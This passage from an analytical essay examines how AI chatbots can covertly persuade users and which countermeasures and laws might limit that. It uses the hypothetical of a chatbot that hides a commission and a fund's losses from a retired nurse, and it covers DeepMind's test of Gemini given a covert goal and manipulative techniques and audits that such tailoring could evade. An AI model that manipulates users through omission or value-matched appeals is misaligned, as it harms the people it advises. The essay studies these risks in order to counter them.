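Labels had a clearer effect on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on social media posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A picture can't serve as evidence that something happened if a model made it, but the soundness of an argument for paying student-athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

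Labels can also affect how people rate a message. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an experiment in which people rated AI-written pro-vaccination messages above those from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but preferred the agency's messages once they knew the source of each. As with matched ads, people may rate a message differently without being more or less persuaded by it.

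Chatbots can persuade people who know they are talking to an AI. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on election experiments in which researchers told participants in advance that they would speak with an AI. The chatbots still moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. Because everyone received this notice, the figure doesn't show whether the notice reduced persuasion.

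An AI label could increase persuasion. In experiments that Tomaino and S. Jung published in 2026 in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, participants changed their minds more when they thought their partner was an AI. They also argued back less, using words such as "but" and "however" less often and giving fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino argues that this made them easier to persuade, because people strengthen their own opinions by defending them.

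The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't answer. This is consistent with the experiment on policy messages, where readers also couldn't reply and the AI label made no significant difference.

An AI label could have this unwanted effect only on people who would otherwise take the chatbot for a person, as users did in the Reddit experiment. The nurse knew she was using a chatbot, so a label would have changed little for her. She may already have been arguing less than she would have with a salesman. A notice might help someone like her more if it encouraged her to argue back, perhaps by suggesting objections. Telling people that the AI could be persuaded worked in the experiment, but it would be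 false for a chatbot whose instructions fix the conclusion.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the label matters. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people debated a conspiracy belief with a model that researchers described as either an AI or a person. Confidence in the belief fell 13.8 points more than in a control group when people thought their partner was human, but only about 7.9 points more when they thought it was an AI. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which could have left a more trusting group. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarizes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which such conversations reduced mistaken beliefs whether participants thought their partner was a human or an AI.

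The topics may explain part of the conflict. People can judge an argument about morning exercise from their own experience, so how hard they argue back may matter most. In a debate about a conspiracy, they have to take many facts on trust, and they may trust a person more than a machine. This is a guess, since the experiments also differed in other ways.

### Disclosing the aim

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared an AI label with a disclosure of persuasive intent. In July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 1,500 British participants to three groups. One group saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it, another saw a disclosure that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and a control group saw neither. All participants talked for two to six turns with a chatbot that used the most effective persuasion prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues'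 large British experiments. The chatbot did not have information about the participant's group, so it could not adapt its tactics to the notice. Disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion.

Warnings also helped in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). Before talking with a model that tried to change their views, some participants saw a general warning and others saw none. In the second study, another group saw the warning along with information about the model's specific motives. The researchers also measured people's general trust in AI before and after the conversation, which is useful because a warning that made people distrust every chatbot could lead them to reject good advice as well as bad.

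These studies are the closest to the nurse's situation, but she would learn less from knowing that a chatbot is meant to persuade her than from knowing who gains if it does. A doctor's chatbot that urges people to take their medicine is also meant to persuade. If the nurse knew about the commission, she would know that the company's interest may differ from her own and what to check. A company that profits from concealing its aim has little reason to disclose it unless the law requires it to.

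### Inoculation

Inoculation prepares people for persuasion by showing them a weakened example in advance and explaining what is wrong with it. William McGuire proposed it in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. A weak argument, like a weakened virus, is supposed to provoke a defense without doing damage. For example, someone might show the nurse a clumsy advertisement claiming that every loving grandmother invests today, and explain how it uses guilt to hurry her.

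Inoculation has a good record against ordinary propaganda and misinformation. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which it also protected people against arguments it had not mentioned. The paper also describes a field experiment that showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices between two options. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation helped people tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything.

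*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* proposes giving people direct experience of how AI systems fail, but it bases this proposal on research about other kinds of persuasion. *AI Watchdog* points out that most of that research used static media, so the protection may not extend to a conversation that mixes helpful and manipulative replies.

Value-matched arguments are also hard to inoculate people against. Inoculation usually teaches people to recognize features of a text, such as inflammatory language or a false choice. The nurse's chatbot misled her by leaving out the commission and the bad year, and she could not have spotted either omission from the wording. Inoculation against this method would need to teach people to ask what an adviser has left out.

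### Detecting a tailored message and resisting it

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tested a related technique called boosting, which aims to improve people's ability to make decisions themselves. They showed British women ten ads for beauty products, five designed for extraverts (with lines such as "Love the spotlight") and five for introverts, and asked whether each was aimed at someone with their personality. Before judging the ads, participants read about a trait or filled in a questionnaire about it, and some received their own score. The trait was extraversion or, for comparison, how readily they engage with technology. The analysis covered 284 people in the first experiment and 544 in the second.

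| What participants saw before the ads | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| First experiment: technology questionnaire and score | 64% |
| First experiment: extraversion questionnaire and score | 90% |
| Second experiment: description of technology trait | 70% |
| Second experiment: technology questionnaire, no score | 67% |
| Second experiment: description of extraversion | 72% |
| Second experiment: extraversion questionnaire, no score | 83% |

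Reading about extraversion made almost no difference to how well people detected targeted ads, but answering questions about their own extraversion helped, even without a score. This suggests that thinking about themselves helps people more than only learning which trait advertisers use.

The rise to 90% overstates what the method could do outside the experiment. The researchers used each participant's questionnaire score to decide whether an answer was correct, so telling a woman she was extraverted nearly gave her the answers. Participants also knew that every ad was aimed at a personality type. A chatbot user doesn't know which of many values a reply might appeal to, or whether it is tailored at all.

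Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues did not measure whether the ads became less persuasive, and better detection may not lead to better decisions. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped participants identify it, but helped them distinguish true from false claims only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. In Carrella and colleagues' study, a popup identified the matched ads for participants, who still rated them nearly as highly.

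People can also resist a message without noticing the persuasion. If the nurse routinely looked up the worst year of any investment, she would find the loss even if she didn't realize the chatbot had used her profile. But people who don't notice persuasion, as may have happened in Teng and colleagues' small study, have less reason to check.

An alert during the conversation could give people that reason when they need it, but it also has drawbacks. *AI Watchdog* cites brain-imaging research in which people tended to disregard warnings that interrupted another task and paid more attention to those that came at quieter moments. An alert about the fund might therefore work better just before the nurse confirms the purchase than while she is reading the chatbot's answer.

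### Showing the profile or another frame

A chatbot could also show people the profile it has inferred about them. The nurse might then see "strong concern for grandchildren" next to the advice and understand why the chatbot mentioned them. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tested something similar. They gave people their extraversion scores and measured whether they could detect targeting, but the scores came from a questionnaire. Yun and colleagues showed people charts of values inferred from their own chats, but did not try to persuade them. Neither study shows whether seeing an inferred profile helps people resist an argument based on it.

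The chatbot could also show the nurse how it would recommend the fund to someone who valued independence or status. If the conclusion stayed the same while the reasons changed, she might suspect that the chatbot had chosen the conclusion before the reasons. Neither Carrella's team nor Lorenz-Spreen's tested this.

Showing people a second frame may not be enough. In Matz and colleagues' first experiments, people saw both versions of an ad side by side and still tended to prefer the one that matched their openness or extraversion, though nobody had told them why the versions differed. A second frame might also give the nurse another reason to buy. She would learn more from an answer that started from the same concern for her grandchildren but argued for leaving the money where it was.

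## Limits on what developers and advertisers may do with a value profile

Warnings leave most of the checking to the nurse. The company holds her profile, writes the chatbot's instructions and knows about the commission, so limits on the company could protect her even if she never suspects anything. Developers can build some of these limits into their systems, while other limits depend on contracts or law.

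### Limits built into the system

The most obvious limit is on the attributes a model will adopt. Sorensen and colleagues suggested that developers might rule out hateful ones, and Kirk and colleagues would let each company set further limits. Neither team tested whether such limits reduce manipulation. These limits would do little for the nurse, because no developer would ban love of one's grandchildren. A longer list would also hurt honest users. If a developer barred religious perspectives to prevent misuse, believers could no longer get advice in keeping with their faith.

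In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers may explicitly request a perspective, but the model should not infer that preference only from a guess about what the person wants to hear. It may still use priorities the person has mentioned. When helping someone compare job offers, for instance, it can take into account that she wanted predictable hours, provided it shows her this assumption and lets her correct it.

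Under that rule, the nurse's chatbot would have to tell her it was assuming that the money was for her grandchildren and that she could leave it invested for years. She could reply that she might need it in two years. Honest personalization would need only a few extra sentences per answer, but these would not reveal the commission. The rule is also still mostly an aim. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not fully reflect the revised document.

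Another safeguard would let the chatbot use the profile to answer the nurse but not to sell to her. In the earlier formula for a persuader's choice of words, the model could then depend on the user's profile U or on the operator's aim g, but never on both. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a similar general principle, called purpose limitation, which requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars them from reusing the data in ways incompatible with those purposes.

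In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, withholding personal information would have reduced the persuasive effect by only about a twentieth. Keeping what customers confide out of sales pitches would therefore do more to stop a company from exploiting that information than to weaken its pitches. It could also interfere with good advice. EU rules on investment advice require firms to ask about a client's circumstances and recommend only suitable products, so a bank's chatbot would need an exception to comply.

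On contested questions, a model could be Overton-pluralistic and set out several reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues proposed this but did not test whether it makes people harder to persuade. The nurse would read a case for the fund, one for the deposit account and perhaps one for splitting the money, but the company could still give the fund the best arguments. Someone who had asked for her own church's view might also be annoyed to receive a survey of opinion, so giving several answers works better as a default than as a fixed rule.

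### Comparing answers under different profiles

An auditor can ask a chatbot the same question many times and change only the profile. Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination similarly, by sending identical applications under different names. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) put short biographies of invented users before political questions and found that larger models tended to give answers that suited the biography. They were studying flattery, but an auditor could use the method to look for a hidden aim.

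Here is an invented audit of two chatbots, each of which answers the nurse's question 200 times under each profile.

| Chatbot and profile | Recommends the fund | Mentions the bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, user needs the money in two years | 5% | 95% |
| Honest, user can wait twenty years | 80% | 95% |
| Company's, user needs the money in two years | 90% | 70% |
| Company's, user can wait twenty years | 92% | 93% |

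The honest chatbot changes its recommendation for a good reason, since someone who needs her savings soon should avoid a fund that can lose a third of its value. It mentions the possible loss equally often to both users. The company's chatbot recommends the fund to nearly everyone and omits the possible loss more often when it matters most. That gap of 23 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

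An auditor who looked only for changed recommendations would flag the honest chatbot and pass the company's. So before the test, the auditor has to decide which differences in a user's values or circumstances justify a different recommendation, and which facts every user should get. The list of facts should be short, so that a chatbot can still mention university fees only to users who have someone to send to university.

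### Rules on manipulation and political targeting

OpenAI's rules on political manipulation are stricter than its rules on perspective. The Model Spec of February 2025 told models not to facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists this among the platform rules, which neither developers nor users can override. In the October version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI also committed not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy. The 2026 revision makes human agency one of five core values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and considers them similar in philosophy and practice.

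The Model Spec describes how models should behave, and usage policies set out what customers may do. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning, lobbying and exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Anthropic relaxed its ban on campaign material in September 2025 but still prohibited targeting voters. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic added that Claude should appeal to people's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. That rule, the closest to the nurse's case, would allow the chatbot to mention her grandchildren but not to play on guilt that has nothing to do with the fund.

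Models do not always follow such documents. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published rules, often using a model from the same developer as judge. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but scored lower on some important ones, including the rule on political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time. These scores are weak evidence of how current models behave, because both developers have since released newer models and a judge from the same developer might miss the same problems as the model it judges.

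### Persuasion in safety frameworks

A safety framework commits a developer to measuring whether a model has dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards if it does. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and weapons of mass destruction, and rated each risk from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced that version on April 15, tracks three categories, which do not include persuasion. OpenAI's recent models had already reached the "medium" level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

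OpenAI defended the change by pointing out that its Model Spec already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that persuasion is no longer even a research category. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or deal with it through its other policies. OpenAI's defense is incomplete, because a company can't learn from a rule about use how persuasive its next model will be. The rule also covers only politics, so it would not protect the nurse, who was buying a fund.

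In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* links the decision to a new model's cyber capabilities and the breach of Hugging Face's systems, and does not mention persuasion.

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 as a critical capability level, meaning a level at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Under the current version, 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in additional harm "at severe scale." Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

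If a model reached the level, Google would have to develop safeguards, which might include further training, monitoring and checks on who is using the model. Before releasing the model outside the company, it would also have to write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It may consider whether other companies' public models are just as capable and less well protected, since its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning is sensible for one company, but if every developer used it, weak safeguards at one could justify weak safeguards at the rest.

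Version 3.1 also added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. So far, this tier covers weapons and the loss of human control over AI, but not manipulation. A single company selling a bad fund to several thousand pensioners would probably fall below Google's threshold.

### DeepMind's test of models with a covert goal

The evidence behind Google's approach includes *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study of Gemini 3 Pro that DeepMind published in March 2026. The study included nine experiments on public policy, health and finance, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The finance task closely resembles the nurse's decision.

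Participants in that task believed they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a stable fund and a riskier one. Then they either talked with Gemini for at least five turns or read a set of cards. Both the model and the cards favored the fund the researchers had chosen. Finally, they divided the money again and decided whether to stake a small real bonus on their strategy.

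Gemini had a covert goal in both conditions. In one, it was also instructed to use specific manipulative techniques, and in the other, it was instructed not to deceive the participant or invent information. The team had another model search the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was instructed not to deceive.

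This difference had surprisingly little effect on what people did. In finance, both versions changed more minds than the cards and led more people to stake their bonus, with no significant difference between the two. The manipulative version did better only at strengthening the views of people who already leaned its way. In public policy, neither version was significantly more effective. In health, however, only the manipulative version changed more minds than the cards, and the version with just a goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening existing views.

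Beliefs changed less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to guilt or fear, and more often in those where it maligned other people or groups. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not predict results in another.

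A ban on manipulative techniques might therefore remove the cues without removing most of the influence. The nurse's chatbot could pass a test for the eight cues, because omission is not one of them.

But the study can't show how much of Gemini's influence was manipulation. The comparison group read cards, so part of the effect may come from having a conversation, which could have helped people understand the funds. A third condition in which Gemini had no covert goal would have separated the two effects. The researchers also count any change in the intended direction, even if a sound argument produced it. They leave highly personalized techniques and vulnerable groups to future work. Because they did not give Gemini a profile of the participant, the largest test of manipulation by a developer doesn't estimate what a value profile adds.

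### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law sets limits that do not depend on a developer's goodwill. To see how two laws apply to the same message, suppose a political party pays the company to promote a yes vote in a referendum on pensions. The nurse asks her chatbot about the reform. It truthfully replies that a yes vote would keep the pension system solvent, so that her grandchildren won't have to rescue it. It doesn't mention that the reform would cut her own pension or that the party paid for the answer.

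Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025 and bans certain uses of AI outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Its ban on manipulation has four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort someone's behavior materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
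3. The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The appeal to the grandchildren is neither subliminal nor false, so on its own it probably would not meet the first condition. Hiding the sponsor and the pension cut might count as deceptive, and a voter who doesn't know she will lose money would struggle to make an informed decision. The third condition is harder to prove, because nobody can observe how the nurse would have voted without the message.

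The case would probably fail on the fourth condition. One vote almost never decides a referendum, so her own decision is unlikely to harm her. A regulator could argue that thousands of such messages together harmed a group, but would have to show that they changed the result or were likely to. The fund is a stronger case because losing a third of one's savings could well be significant harm. Article 5 therefore seems more likely to prohibit value-matched sales pitches than value-matched political messages, even though the political messages may worry people more.

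A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. It has the same threshold of significant harm but does not require a deceptive technique. The retired nurse's age matters only if the chatbot exploits a weakness that comes from it, such as failing memory. Her love for her grandchildren and her guilt about seeing them too seldom are not on the list.

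The DeepMind team points out that this approach defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome. They argue that developers should also count an attempt to manipulate as a harm, partly because developers can observe a model's behavior before release more reliably than its effects. Legislators have reason to be more cautious, because a ban without a harm threshold could cover a good deal of ordinary advertising, and perhaps an anti-smoking chatbot that pushes too hard.

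### The EU regulation on political advertising

Regulation (EU) 2024/900 has applied in full since October 2025. It covers messages in any medium, whether or not they cause harm, if they are published for a political actor or are paid for and designed to influence a vote. The party paid for the chatbot's answer about pensions, so that answer is very likely a political advertisement. The answer about the fund is not one, and an unpaid answer to the pensions question probably would not be either.

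A company may use personal data to target online political advertising only if it collected the data from the person herself, she explicitly consented to its use specifically for political advertising, and the company does not use sensitive data to profile her. The nurse told the chatbot about her grandchildren but never agreed to a political use of those remarks, so the message breaks the consent condition.

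The company could reply that it didn't target her, since she started the conversation. The regulation defines targeting as the use of personal data to address an advertisement only to a specific person or group. An answer written for one woman from her profile seems to fit that definition, although the wording better describes choosing an audience than choosing an argument.

Consent would not make every value profile lawful. The sensitive categories include political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can be sensitive even if they reveal these only indirectly. A record that someone cares about her grandchildren is probably safe, but a record that she scores high on loyalty, authority and purity is much less so, because those scores help to predict political views. A party could therefore appeal to the nurse's family feeling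 with her consent, but it would still be illegal to use a stored record of the religious farmer's faith to appeal to that faith, even if he had agreed. The law distinguishes the two cases by the kind of data used, regardless of whether the argument is honest.

The regulation would also require the nurse's message to carry a label identifying it as a political advertisement, the sponsor's name and a link to the referendum. Because the company used her data, it would have to explain its main targeting criteria and state whether it had used AI. She would still not learn about the cut to her pension, since the regulation does not require an advertisement to be balanced.

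These duties have hurt legitimate campaigns. Google and Meta blamed the regulation's requirements when they stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in 2025. Their withdrawal left small parties with fewer cheap ways to reach voters.

### Private conversations and open models

Journalists and rival parties can inspect an advertisement that thousands of people see, and the EU regulation provides for a public archive of online political ads. But only the nurse sees her chatbot's answer, and an archive of such answers would either reveal what users confided or omit the details that show how the company tailored them.

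Outside auditors can create test accounts instead. If a chatbot manipulates a share p of users, and the test accounts resemble users in general, the number of accounts needed for a 95% chance of including at least one target is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a chatbot manipulates 2% of its users, the susceptible share in Williams and colleagues' simulations, auditors would need 149 test accounts for a 95% chance that at least one is targeted. If it manipulates one user in a thousand, they would need about 3,000. Each account would need a believable history, perhaps months long, and a system that picks its targets by signs of loneliness or guilt might never select an invented person. The auditors would also have to recognize the manipulation, which is difficult if every sentence is true. The company could search its logs far more easily, but it has a reason not to, because it earns the commission.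 An independent auditor with access to those logs and the chatbot's instructions would be better placed than either, though this access would reduce users' privacy.

Developers lose most of their control over a model when they openly release its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model, train it further and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor conversations or close an account. Google acknowledges in its framework that releasing weights may let others remove the safeguards. The framework still allows Google to release a model that has reached a critical level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

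The two EU laws still apply to whoever uses an open model, and the ban in Article 5 covers use as well as sale. But a regulator has to learn that the messages exist before it can enforce either law. A campaign that runs a model on its own server and sends each voter a private message leaves no record with any AI developer, and recipients would have to compare their messages to notice that the reasons differed.
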